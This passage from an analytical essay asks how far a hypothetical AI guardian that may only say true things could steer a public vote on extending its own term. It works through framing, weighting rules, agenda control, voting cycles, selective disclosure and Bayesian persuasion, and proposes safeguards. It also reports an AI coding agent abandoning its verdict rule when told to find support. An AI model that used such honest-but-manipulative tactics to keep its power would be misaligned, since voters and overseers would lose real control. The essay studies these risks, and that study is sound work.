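The third step of the procedure is to give both sides the same growth forecast, which leaves most of the gap in place, at $249 against $18. Investment returns are facts too, as Nordhaus could answer, but using them to weigh the interests of people a century away assumes that the saving habits of people alive today should set that weight, which is a value premise. Many philosophers reject any discount for lateness as unfair to people born later. Even if they are right, the last row shows that a factor of more than three remains. That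 difference comes from *η*, and so from how far one favours a poorer present over a richer future.

The choice between discount rates of 1.4 and 4.3 per cent makes only some climate policies an open question. A measure that prevents the damage for $5 is worth its cost at both rates, and one that costs $300 is not worth it at either. The verdict depends on the choice of rate only if the measure costs between about $15 and $249.

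### When the facts will not settle

The procedure assumes that people can agree on the facts first. *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (Sarewitz, 2004) argues that research often makes such agreement harder. Complex problems have an "excess of objectivity", meaning so many sound findings that each side can assemble a scientifically respectable set to support its position. In one of the paper's cases, oceanographers wanted to measure global warming by sending sound across the ocean, and biologists feared the sound would harm whales. An expert panel could neither confirm the harm nor rule it out. The oceanographers took its report as permission to go ahead, while the biologists took it as support for their opposition.

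His clearest example is the American presidential election of 2000, which was decided by the vote count in Florida. The certified margin was 537 votes, but machines had rejected more than 175,000 ballots because they seemed to show too many choices or none. A later unofficial recount showed that either candidate could have won, depending on the criteria for a valid ballot. Even counting votes therefore required a value judgment about whether to count what voters intended or only what they had marked properly.

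Another of Sarewitz's examples has held up less well. In 2004, surface thermometers showed more warming than satellites and weather balloons did, which gave climate sceptics respectable evidence. Within a few years, scientists traced much of the mismatch to errors in the satellite and balloon records. So it is worth trying to settle the facts, even though the political dispute outlasted this one, as Sarewitz predicted.

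Several experiments have tested how much capable people's conclusions differ when they are given the same data. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many analysts, one data set*, asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. The teams' estimates of dark-skinned players' odds of getting a red card ranged from slightly lower than light-skinned players' (an odds ratio of 0.89) to almost three times as high (2.93). Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their prior beliefs readily explained the spread.

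In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams survey data from 31 countries and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. The teams produced results from 1,253 statistical models. Just over half of the estimates were indistinguishable from zero, about a quarter were significantly negative, and 17 per cent were significantly positive. Some teams drew two conclusions, one for each measure of immigration. Of the 89 conclusions, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it and 12 called it untestable with these data. The organisers catalogued the teams' decisions and surveyed their skills and beliefs, but these left 95 per cent of the variation in the estimates unexplained.

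Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the study had tested several hypotheses at once, because the teams could choose among measures of immigration and six policy areas. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they wanted to reproduce the usual situation in social science, where researchers have a given hypothesis and data that seem to suit it. Both points are fair. Some of the disagreement was about what the question meant, which is also common in politics.

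AI analysts have since made it practical to run such experiments while varying one thing at a time. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran 4,946 analyses of three datasets and told every analyst exactly which quantity to estimate, which largely answers Engzell's objection. The conclusions still diverged. The researchers also told some analysts that the hypothesis was implausible and explicitly encouraged others to search for supporting results. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed between these groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. An AI auditor rejected more than half of the analyses by agents told to seek confirmation, compared with about a fifth of the rest. Excluding the rejected analyses narrowed the gap but did not close it. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible, without further encouragement,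 made only a modest difference.

An AI can also draw opposite conclusions from nearly the same numbers. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the immigration task to two coding agents, with twenty runs each. When they told one agent, Claude Code, to look for results that supported the hypothesis, its estimates barely changed, but the share of runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10 to 90 per cent. It had mostly dropped the rule for turning estimates into a verdict. Agreeing on a rule in advance would help. Alizadeh and colleagues also cite a re-analysis of the human teams' work that linked researchers' prior views to their models and conclusions, although the original study had found no significant association.

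Some of this openness disappears once people define their terms. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 AI agents test six hypotheses about trading in an American stock fund. The middle half of the agents' estimates of volume growth spanned more than ten percentage points a year. Nearly all of that spread came from whether they counted shares or dollars. Among agents that made the same choice, the spread was at most a quarter of a point. Settling a single choice also narrowed the spread sharply for most of the other hypotheses, though much less for the one about market efficiency. But a checklist made in advance can miss choices that matter. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of the 1,120 items that Bertran and colleagues recovered from their agents' analyses fell outside a fixed list of categories, and one unlisted decision changed a conclusion.

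A question that facts could settle in principle may still be open when people have to vote on it. None of these studies shows that the facts are indeterminate. Immigration either reduces support for pensions in those countries or it doesn't, and better data might show which. But a real handover vote would have a deadline, and the forecast of 3 per cent would rest on hundreds of choices like those made in these studies. Voters who distrusted the forecast could find defensible analyses with other answers.

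### Whether a better reasoner would find the answer

A moral realist can object that the procedure measures human limitations. In 1750 many educated people defended slavery, and a panel drawn from them would have classed its abolition as a matter on which reasonable people differ. They were wrong, and their weightings were inadmissible, however widely respected. The procedure does not protect against a prejudice that everyone applying it shares. The question of the handover may also have an answer that a wiser species or a superhuman guardian would see.

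Derek Parfit gave the best-known modern argument that moral disputes have answers on which good reasoners would agree. In *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination*, Baumann (2018) reconstructs the argument as starting from the Kantian idea that people should follow the principles everyone could rationally will. Parfit held that everyone has strong reasons to want what is best from an impartial point of view. The principles everyone could will are therefore those whose general acceptance would make things go best, which are the principles rule consequentialists recommend. They are also very probably the principles nobody could reasonably reject, which is the contractualist test. Parfit compared the three traditions to climbers on different sides of the same mountain, because he thought they were arriving at the same principles.

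Baumann grants the convergence for the sake of argument, but objects that the three theories would still disagree about why an act is right. That is a problem for Parfit's defence of realism, but it would hardly matter in the handover vote, because voters can agree on the verdict without agreeing on the reasons for it. The convergence is much less secure than this concession suggests, though. Defenders of all three traditions have complained that Parfit misrepresents their view and favours a rival. Also, a principle about making things go best doesn't settle whether a safer world or a freer one is better. Parfit himself thought that many comparisons of value are imprecise, so that neither outcome is better and they are not exactly equal either. A realist can therefore conclude that, as a matter of moral truth, either choice about the handover is permissible.

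In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog puts the odds at perhaps 60 per cent that people could in principle create AIs able to find the correct answers to major moral questions. The essay argues that people know many things nobody can verify directly, such as that the universe did not begin five minutes ago, even though evolution never selected them for philosophical skill, and that developers could aim for that skill deliberately. Human philosophers might grade the reasoning of AIs slightly better at philosophy than they are, and those AIs could then grade the next generation. The essay also describes Carl Shulman's proposal to train AIs with different methods of forming beliefs, see which methods do best on questions with checkable answers, and trust those methods on the rest.

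The essay acknowledges that this could fail. The ideal Kantian may be no better or worse a philosopher than the ideal utilitarian, in which case more skill would lead to several different views and never to agreement. Careful reflection might only make a thinker's views more consistent with their starting point. Bentham's Bulldog suggests trusting AIs where several different ones agree. That is sensible only if they reach their views independently, and the stock-fund experiment gives some reason for caution. Gao and Xiao found that the spread of the agents' estimates hardly changed when AI reviewers criticised their reports, but collapsed when the agents saw the five top-rated reports, largely because they imitated them.

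Another doubt concerns the structure of moral truth. *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz, 2025) starts from a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that true things form a connected web into which lies do not fit. Truths about a subject are consistent if they never contradict each other, and coherent if they also support each other, so that some follow from others. In an example Queloz takes from Nicholas Rescher, someone describes a three-by-three grid containing one cross. If they forget that the cross is not in the third column, they can work it out from the other facts: there is only one cross, it is not in the top or bottom row, and it is not in the middle square of the third column. A detective uses the same property to expose colluding witnesses, because their story sooner or later clashes with something she knows.

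Queloz argues that truths about value may not fit together in this way, because values are plural, incompatible and hard to measure against each other. Knowing that safety and freedom both matter is not enough to work out how much of one to give up for the other. An AI would then struggle to infer the moral truths it does not already know, and people would have to do more of their own practical thinking. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) disagrees and attributes this difficulty to the design of current AI systems, which it describes as indifferent to systematic structure in any domain. If that is correct, a guardian with a different design might do much better than today's models.

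The important issue for the truth-only rule is whether people could check such a guardian's findings. Suppose the question of the handover has a right answer, the guardian knows it, and the answer is to extend its term. A guardian that had found no answer and wanted to stay would give voters much the same speech. Voters also couldn't test its judgement the way the detective tests her witnesses, because a mistake about the value of self-government might not contradict anything they know. Its decades of accurate warnings would show that it is good at forecasting. On Shulman's proposal, that record would also be some evidence of good judgement in ethics, but Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the right way to reason about checkable questions may be wrong for uncheckable ones.

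People can often recognise a good argument they could never have produced, as students do when they follow a difficult proof. If the guardian published its full reasoning, and critics with opposed values had years to attack it and were convinced, the range of admissible weightings would have narrowed and the question might close. Until then, the facts and the standards people actually share leave both answers defensible, which is all premise 1 requires. An answer that only the guardian can see restrains the guardian only if it chooses to report that answer. A sincerely mistaken guardian could also tell voters that the question is already closed, and nobody could show that this was false.

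## Finding which outcomes true arguments can support

A ballot may include options for which the guardian has no honest case. To find them, one has to try to build each case.

Suppose campaigners add two proposals to the three already in the handover vote. One would pass the guardian's powers to a new world assembly, and the other would give them all to a single powerful state. Suppose also that voters agree on how to score each option out of ten for safety, self-government and fairness. Fairness here means how evenly an option shares power among countries. "Partial handback" is the proposal to let the guardian keep only its monitoring of pathogens and rival AI systems.

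| Option | Safety | Self-government | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the guardian's term | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Hand back on the agreed date | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Pass powers to a world assembly | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Partial handback | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Hand everything to one state | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The scores are invented. In a real campaign people would argue about them, which would give the guardian more room than it has here.

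### Five choices that need no false statement

A guardian that wants the extension to win must first choose what to compare it with. It can truthfully say that the extension beats the single state on every score. The comparison with handing back on time is much less favorable, because the extension is five points better on safety but five points worse on self-government. A guardian that wants to leave can likewise compare its option with the single state, because handing back on time beats the single state on every score.

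The guardian then chooses which value to put first. Bench-Capon (2003), in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, describes a debate in which one side wants to raise taxes to promote equality and the other wants to lower them to promote enterprise, although both sides agree about the effects and care about both values. Discover Society's *Framing unpopular policies and creating policy winners* (2018) describes how policy-makers can rescue an unpopular policy by framing it to appeal to attitudes their audience already has. In the handover campaign, a speech about safety favours the extension, while one about fairness favours the assembly.

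Listeners are less likely to notice how a speaker combines the values. She can give each value a weight and add up the weighted scores. She can rank the values and use the lower ones only to break ties (a lexicographic ordering). She can also set a minimum for each score, or judge every option by its worst score. *ParetoChat* (2026), which describes an AI assistant for planning problems, gives a harmless example of how much this choice matters. A user assigning delivery orders to couriers repeatedly asked for the shortest possible delay. The assistant kept turning the request into a weighted sum, in which other goals still counted, until the user explicitly asked for a lexicographic ordering.

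The guardian could also cite true precedents for different outcomes. To argue for keeping its power, it could cite the election of 1940, when Europe was at war and American voters gave Franklin Roosevelt a third term, which no president had served before. To argue for giving its power up, it could cite George Washington, who left office in 1797 after two terms, although he could probably have won another. For the partial handback, it could cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors monitor nuclear material in countries that otherwise run their own affairs.

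Finally, the guardian can choose which question to raise first. Voters who have just agreed that nobody should triple a risk to their children will find it awkward to end the guardian's term. The order of questions had a similar effect in the 1950 survey about communist journalists.

The finished case might read like this:

> Giving my powers to one state would leave you less safe, less free and less equal than extending my term. If you put safety first because a catastrophe cannot be undone, the extension scores nine, and nothing else on the ballot scores more than five. American voters kept an experienced president for a third term in 1940, when Europe was at war.

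To argue for the assembly, the guardian could keep the opening comparison, appeal to fairness in place of safety and find a different precedent.

### What a change of weights can reach

Suppose a voter gives safety 40 per cent of the weight and the other two values 30 per cent each. The extension scores 9 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.3 = 6. Handing back on time and the assembly each score 5.5, the partial handback scores 5 and the single state scores 3. If the voter moves 10 percentage points from safety to self-government, handing back on time leads by 6 to 5.5. If she moves them to fairness instead, the assembly leads by the same margin. All three weightings look admissible, so the guardian can reach any of these three outcomes by suggesting a modest change in emphasis.

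Because the weights add up to 1, the extension always totals 4 plus five times the weight on safety. The same formula applies to handing back on time, using the weight on self-government, and to the assembly, using the weight on fairness. So the winner is the option tied to the most heavily weighted value.

The partial handback totals 5 under any weights. The largest of the three weights is at least a third, so the leading option always totals at least 5.67 and the partial handback never wins. Yet no other option beats it on every score. *ParetoChat* calls an option like this "unsupported", and *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) warns that adding up weighted scores tends to favour extreme options over compromises. If the partial handback scored 6 on every value, it would win whenever no value had more than 40 per cent of the weight.

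The partial handback wins even with its actual scores if voters judge each option by its worst score, which is 5 for the partial handback and at most 4 for the others. A cautious person could defend that rule by arguing that a good settlement should not badly neglect anything people care about. The partial handback also wins if voters blend the worst score with the plain average of the three scores, as long as the worst score gets more than 40 per cent of the weight.

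This is a case of a general theorem in *Integral Global Optimality Conditions and an Algorithm for Multiobjective Problems* (2022). If a rule picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall from an ideal is smallest, then any option that no rival beats on every score will win under some set of weights. A guardian that is allowed to choose both the combining rule and the weights can therefore make any of four of the five options win.

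The guardian can use true arguments to make an honest case for many outcomes, but not for the single state, which does worse than every other option on every score. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) restates the theorem behind this for weighted sums. If every weight is positive, no other option can beat the winner in one respect without doing worse in another. Judging options by their worst score doesn't help the single state either. A rule that selected it would have to reward an option for being less safe, less free and less fair, and no reasonable person holds such a rule.

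That bound depends on which values are on the list. Suppose the guardian proposes a fourth value, quick decisions by human beings in an emergency, on which the single state scores 9 and every other outcome scores 4. If the original three values share the remaining weight equally, the single state wins once the new value has about 35 per cent of the total. Critics could answer that the scores for safety and self-government already include the benefits of quick human decisions, so the guardian is counting them twice. The bound therefore holds only if someone controls which values go on the list.

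Most policy arguments don't have scores, but Bench-Capon offers a way to do a similar analysis without them. The analyst lists the arguments, notes which ones attack which, and labels each with the value it serves. An audience is a ranking of those values. An attack fails if the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. Some arguments survive for every audience, some for only certain audiences, and some for none. An outcome is reachable if an argument for it survives for at least one reasonable audience.

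Bench-Capon applies this to a standard case in legal philosophy. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own and takes some from the house of Carla, another diabetic, to save his life. The argument that he was justified is based on the value of life. The objection that he violated Carla's property rights is based on the value of property, as is the reply that he can respect those rights by compensating her. Audiences that rank life higher and audiences that rank property higher both conclude that Hal was justified and owes compensation. But another philosopher adds that nobody should die for being poor, so Hal could have taken the insulin even if he had no money, and therefore owes nothing even if he has some. For anyone who ranks life above property, this defeats the demand for compensation. The two audiences now disagree about whether Hal owes compensation, but both still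 conclude that he was justified.

A fact defeats an argument that conflicts with it, whatever the audience values most. For example, if someone objects that Hal put Carla's own life at risk, the fact that she had plenty of insulin defeats the objection. Even a guardian that knew every argument could not argue against such a fact without breaking the truth-only rule.

*Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (2011) gives an example with three values in which every argument survives for some audience, but only two survive for every audience. A voter could check all six rankings of three values by hand. Ten values have more than 3.6 million rankings, and a guardian could search those for a convenient one far more easily than a voter could.

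### When the order of votes decides

With a group, the guardian has another way to steer that doesn't require changing anyone's mind. For example, three voters might accept all the scores but weigh the values differently. The table shows their weights and the resulting totals.

| Voter | Safety / self-government / fairness | Extend | Hand back on time | Assembly | Partial handback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
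| Ana | 10% / 75% / 15% | 4.5 | 7.75 | 4.75 | 5 |
| Bilal | 35% / 25% / 40% | 5.75 | 5.25 | 6 | 5 |
| Chen | 50% / 35% / 15% | 6.5 | 5.75 | 4.75 | 5 |

In majority votes between two options at a time, the extension beats handing back on time, because Bilal and Chen prefer it. Handing back on time beats the assembly, because Ana and Chen prefer it. But the assembly beats the extension, because Ana and Bilal prefer it. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each voter's preferences are consistent.

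If voters choose between two of these options and then between the winner and the third, the third always wins. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore get the extension by first holding a vote between handing back on time and the assembly, or get the assembly by first holding a vote between handing back on time and the extension.

With the partial handback added, a series of majority votes can lead the three voters to an option they all like less than the one they started with. Suppose they start from handing back on time, as the treaty requires, and consider the alternatives one at a time. They replace it with the extension, then the extension with the assembly, and finally the assembly with the partial handback, which Ana and Chen like slightly better. Yet all three voters prefer handing back on time to the partial handback. This pattern of preferences comes from *Who Controls the Agenda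 Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022). The single state still cannot be reached, because all three voters rank it last.

A single voter's preferences can also form a cycle. Nurmi, in *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences*, imagines someone comparing three universities on research, teaching and wider impact. University A is best on research, B on teaching and C on impact, and the remaining rankings are such that A beats B on two criteria, B beats C on two and C beats A on two. Someone who prefers whichever university wins on more criteria will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A speaker can lead her to any of the three by choosing the order in which she compares the pairs.

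Feld and Grofman (1990) show in *Voting in One's Head as a Source of Nearly Transitive Individual Preferences* that this can happen only within limits. They model a person who decides by a majority vote among her several perspectives, each with its own ideal policy. Her preferences can form a circle only among options that surround the centre of her views fairly closely. If one option is clearly further from that centre than another, she will reject it whatever the order of the questions.

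### McKelvey's theorem and Riker's heresthetic

In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976), the political scientist Richard McKelvey treated policies as points in a space with two or more dimensions, such as safety and self-government. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers whichever policy is closer to it. McKelvey proved that if every policy would lose a majority vote to some other policy, a finite series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other. The final policy may even be one that every voter likes less than some alternative. His *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) extends the result to a much wider range of preferences.

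The mechanism is easiest to see with three voters. If a line runs through the ideal points of two of them, a policy on one side of the line and its mirror image on the other are equally far from both voters. A proposal just short of the mirror image is slightly closer to both, so they will vote for it. The next proposal uses the line through a different pair. By choosing the lines carefully, the agenda setter can make each proposal land further out than the last. A policy can withstand every challenger only if every line that divides the voters evenly passes through it, and moving a single voter usually breaks this condition.

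Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) point out in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* that an agenda setter can use the theorem only under demanding conditions. The setter must know everyone's preferences, be free to make as many proposals as necessary, however different they are, and be able to start from the status quo instead of saving it for the final vote. Voters must accept even a tiny improvement and choose the better option in each vote without thinking about later ones.

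William Riker, another political scientist, coined the word "heresthetic", from the Greek for choosing, to mean arranging a choice so that one's own side wins. Rhetoric works by persuading people, but with heresthetic, Riker (1991) wrote, "conviction is at best secondary or not involved at all". Ana, Bilal and Chen never change their views, yet the order of the votes decides what they get. A truth-only rule allows the guardian to recommend an order of votes and give a true reason for it, such as that voters should first settle whether it is leaving and then discuss who comes next.

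### Limits on agenda control

Feld and colleagues argue that the theorem exaggerates what an agenda setter can do in practice. They use the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half the voters on either side. Its centre is roughly the centre of opinion. If its radius is *r*, a single vote can move the outcome at most 2*r* further from that centre, so moving it 20*r* further takes at least ten votes. Two votes are enough to reach any point closer to the centre than the status quo. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small compared with the spread of voters' ideal points, and usually smaller when there are more voters. In a worldwide vote, a guardian could easily use the agenda to steer towards a compromise. Reaching an extreme would require a long series of proposals that swung wildly from side to side, and people would probably notice.

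Ordinary parliamentary procedure is another obstacle, because it usually puts the status quo into the final vote. If that vote had to be between handing back on time and the surviving alternative, Ana, Bilal and Chen would reject the assembly or the partial handback, so the extension would be the only alternative that could win.

Voters can also look ahead. In 1984 Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed that this limits what an agenda setter can achieve if the whole agenda is fixed in advance. Ali and colleagues find that the protection can fail if the setter chooses each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote. Suppose the guardian controls three rounds of proposals and likes the partial handback best, then the assembly, then the extension, then handing back on time. It first proposes the extension. Ana and Chen foresee that the process will end in the partial handback,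 which they like less than handing back on time. But if they reject the extension, the guardian can use the two remaining rounds to bring in the assembly, which they like less than the partial handback. So they vote for the extension.

For this to work in general, every policy other than the setter's favourite must have some alternative that both the setter and a majority prefer to it. Ali and colleagues show that this almost always holds in standard models with three or more dimensions. The process also needs enough rounds and a deadline, because the setter is much weaker if the matter can be reopened indefinitely. The handover has a deadline and involves three values, but the guardian would still need sole control over what goes to a vote, which is a much greater power than permission to speak.

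Cycles may also be uncommon. If three voters rank three options at random, only 12 of the 216 combinations, or about 6 per cent, produce one. Majorities cannot cycle if everyone places the options along the same line, such as from most to least power for the guardian, and likes options less the further they lie from a favourite point. The political theorist Gerry Mackie re-examined Riker's historical examples and argued that cycles are rare in real politics. Ingham (2013) replies that Mackie greatly overstates the case, and finds no solid evidence that public discussion removes cycles. He adds that cycles are much less troubling when ordinary citizens decide policy themselves. However, a guardian that helped draft the options could look for a set that produced a cycle, so the record of ordinary politics may understate the risk.

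People can also refuse the agenda. Ana, Bilal and Chen could rank all the options on a single ballot, or hold every pairwise vote and publish the results. They would then discover the cycle and know that the majority had no clear choice. They would need a rule for breaking the cycle, and different rules could favour different options, but they could adopt one before anybody knew which option it would help. A single listener can similarly ask to see all five options side by side before she hears a speech about any of them.

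### What makes fewer outcomes reachable

The guardian could argue for three outcomes by changing its weights because they didn't have to be consistent with those it had used before. Suppose they did, and that last year it argued for letting cities opt out of its surveillance, which lowered safety by two points and raised self-government by one. Under weighted scoring, that position requires giving self-government more than twice the weight of safety. Safety then can't have the largest weight, so the guardian can't consistently argue for the extension. If it also opposed a plan to give up one point of self-government for one point of fairness, self-government must outweigh fairness too, and the only outcome it can still argue for is handing back on time.

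Bench-Capon notes that when a dispute involves only a few values, a single ranking of those values settles many of its arguments, and that speakers may reveal their rankings as they argue. A public record of everything the guardian has argued for would let critics work out how much weight it gives each value and object when a speech did not fit those weights. The record should also show how the guardian combined the values. The guardian should explain any change in method, such as a switch from adding up weighted scores to judging by the worst score.

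The guardian might explain that the opt-out affected a few cities while the handover affects everybody. Sometimes that kind of answer is right, so allowing no exceptions to the record would penalize good judgement. Consistency stops a guardian from choosing new weights for each occasion, but it could still choose convenient weights at the start and build a record by arguing for safety in minor disputes for years before the vote. Even an honest record does little to restrain a guardian that has always put safety first, since it can argue for the extension without contradicting itself.

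Firm judgements that voters already share can rule out more outcomes. If nearly everybody agrees that fairness between countries deserves at most a quarter of the weight, then at least one of safety and self-government must have 37.5 per cent or more, and no weighted sum will favour the assembly. If they agree that no score may fall below 5, only the partial handback is acceptable. But these judgements protect voters only while they remain firm, and a guardian with decades to talk could try to weaken them one at a time.

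Shared judgements about particular cases can be just as useful. Most people in democracies believe that a government must leave office when it loses an election, even if it would keep them somewhat safer than its successor. Anyone who accepts that but still puts safety strictly first in the handover vote has to explain why the guardian is different. They may well have an answer, since no ordinary election has tripled the risk of a global catastrophe, but giving it would commit them to a view about how much extra risk justifies keeping a ruler in power.

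## Working out how far true statements can move a careful listener

Even if the guardian's arguments are all honest, a careful voter knows that it chose which ones to make, and she can allow for that when deciding how far to change her mind. Economists have worked out how far a speaker who cannot lie can move such a listener. Their models mostly concern facts, so we assume for now that the guardian knows things the voters don't and that the voters' values stay fixed.

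### Reading silence as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller whose closed boxes each hold zero to 100 apples. Buyers know that he knows the number. He may say nothing, or something vague, but he can't lie, because anybody can check the box after the sale. If he says, "There are at least six apples in the box," a careful buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, she concludes that the box is empty. Being vague gains him nothing, so he might as well give the true number. Grossman shows that this holds even for a monopolist who will never deal with the same buyer again.

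Economists call this unravelling. Sellers with the fullest boxes speak up, which lowers the average number of apples in the boxes of those who stay silent. That gives the sellers with the next fullest boxes a reason to speak up, and so on down to the empty ones.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but not misreport them. Because he can always reveal everything, he will only make a report that leaves the buyer's estimate of quality at least as high as the full data would. A buyer who understands his motives makes estimates that are correct on average, and estimates that are never too low can be correct on average only if they are never too high. The buyer therefore makes the same estimate she would have made from all the data.

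This reasoning would spoil the guardian's speech about the forty pathogen plots. Voters who know that the guardian wants to stay, and that it knows how many of the plots human agencies had already found, will wonder why it leaves the number out. They will reason that it would have mentioned a number as low as five, and conclude that the agencies had found all forty. The guardian then does better to admit that they had found thirty-eight. Suspicious listeners can therefore make the guardian disclose a fact that a rule against false sentences would let it hide.

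Voters can draw conclusions from the guardian's silence only if they know what it wants. A guardian that wants to stay would hide a high number, and one that wants to leave would hide a low number. If voters don't know which it wants, they can't infer from its silence whether the number is high or low, so their estimate stays somewhere in the middle. That helps a guardian that wants to stay and would otherwise have to admit that the number is thirty-eight. A duty to answer questions would help voters, because they could ask which outcome the guardian prefers.

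Voters also have to know which facts the guardian could have shown them. They won't notice that an audit has been left out if they have never heard of it. Milgrom's proof assumes that the buyer can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know". *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) analyses contracts in which one party has not thought of every possibility. In some cases the better-informed party profits by leaving the other unaware, because it would get a less generous contract if it mentioned what the other had missed. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) notes that in more general models speakers may reveal only part of what they know, and that many outcomes can be stable, depending on how listeners would interpret messages that nobody sends.

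Limited attention weakens the result too. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only *k* of the salesman's facts. In the outcome he describes, the salesman reports the *k* most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst of those. If the guardian has a thousand relevant facts and voters have time for ten, they will not overrate its case on average, but 990 facts will stay hidden. Real listeners are often less suspicious than Milgrom's buyer. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which many listeners were not sceptical enough about withheld information unless they received repeated feedback.

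### A prosecutor who reports everything

A speaker who has to disclose every finding can still choose what to investigate. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) describe a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the correct verdict and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50 per cent. Both initially put that probability at 30 per cent. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but the judge knows what he chose, and the law requires him to report the full outcome.

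With no investigation, the judge acquits everybody. With a perfect one, she convicts the 30 per cent who are guilty. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for three in every seven innocent defendants. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

| Result of the investigation | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
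| Points to guilt | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Clears the defendant | 0 | 40 | 40 |

When the result points to guilt, the probability of guilt is 30 out of 60, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60 per cent of defendants although she knows only 30 per cent are guilty. The prosecutor tells her nothing false, and she knows he designed the investigation to get convictions.

There is a limit to this strategy. For any result *s*, the probability of getting *s* multiplied by the probability of guilt given *s* is the probability that both are true. Every guilty defendant gets exactly one result, so adding these up over all the results gives the original probability of guilt:

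Σ *P*(*s*) × *P*(guilty | *s*) = *P*(guilty)

The judge's beliefs after the investigation must therefore average to her belief before it. Here, 0.6 × 50 per cent plus 0.4 × 0 per cent is 30 per cent. The prosecutor can make her more confident of guilt in some cases only by making her less confident in others. This loses him no convictions, because she would have acquitted those defendants anyway.

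The averaging limit caps how often a careful listener can be persuaded to act. Suppose she starts with a belief of *p* and acts only if it reaches a higher threshold *t*. If it reaches *t* with probability *q*, her average final belief is at least *q* × *t*. Since that average can't exceed *p*, *q* is at most *p* / *t*. For the judge, this is 0.3 / 0.5 = 60 per cent. If she convicted only at 90 per cent or above, the prosecutor could win at most a third of his cases.

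A guardian could use the same strategy in the handover campaign. Suppose voters think there is a 30 per cent chance that human agencies are unready to take over, and will extend the guardian's term if that rises to 50 per cent. The guardian designs a drill that unready agencies always fail and ready ones fail three times in seven. It publishes the design, runs the drill once and reports the result. This strategy gives it a 60 per cent chance of an extension.

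Voters have to believe the guardian's account of the drill, and Kamenica and Gentzkow discuss what could make such an account credible. Medical journals, for instance, require researchers to register a trial before they enrol anyone. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) describes a method in which a language model acting as persuader explains, during the conversation, how its information is structured, without committing to anything beforehand. An enforced truth-only rule would make such an explanation believable, so it would give the guardian a credibility that most politicians lack, as well as restraining it.

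The guardian would gain nothing from being allowed to hide the drill's result. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that if the judge knows which investigation the prosecutor ran, the possible outcomes are the same whether the prosecutor must report every result or may withhold results but not misreport them. They also show that no other form of communication would gain the prosecutor more, so the limit also holds for a speaker with less power to commit.

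### Why the judge is no worse off

The judge can always ignore the investigation and acquit. She convicts only when, given what she has learned, convicting is at least as good as acquitting by her own standards. So on average, she can't do worse than she would have without the investigation.

In this example she does no better either. If she acquitted everybody, she would be right about 70 defendants in 100. After the investigation she correctly convicts 30, correctly acquits 40 and wrongly convicts 30, so she is again right about 70. A perfect investigation would have made her right about all 100. She is guaranteed to do no worse than she would with no information, but not to do as well as she would with everything the prosecutor could have found out. The guarantee also covers only the judge and doesn't protect the 30 innocent people she convicts.

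A judge might get more by bargaining, for example by announcing that she will convict only after a thorough investigation. *Information Bargaining* (2025) explores this idea with five language models, two of which gave answers close enough to established theory to be usable. The behaviour of those two supported the hypotheses that a listener who understands the game can use a more sophisticated rule for responding, and that the speaker's advantage comes partly from proposing first. Voters could reduce the guardian's advantage by telling it in advance what kind of drill would convince them.

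### Explaining facts that everyone already has

In both models, the listener knows what each piece of evidence means. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study a speaker who interprets known facts for the listener without adding new ones. In their example, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. An investor wants to know the chance that the sixth will succeed, and starts out considering every chance from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely.

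If the chance of success was the same for all five companies, the standard formula, which adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of attempts, gives an estimate of 4/7, or 57 per cent. A persuader who wants the investment suggests that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. That raises the estimate to 4/5, or 80 per cent. This explanation also fits the record better, since the probability of this sequence is 1/60 if the chance never changed and 1/12 if it changed after the second company. An investor who prefers whichever explanation makes the record more likely will accept the persuader's, even if the chance never changed.

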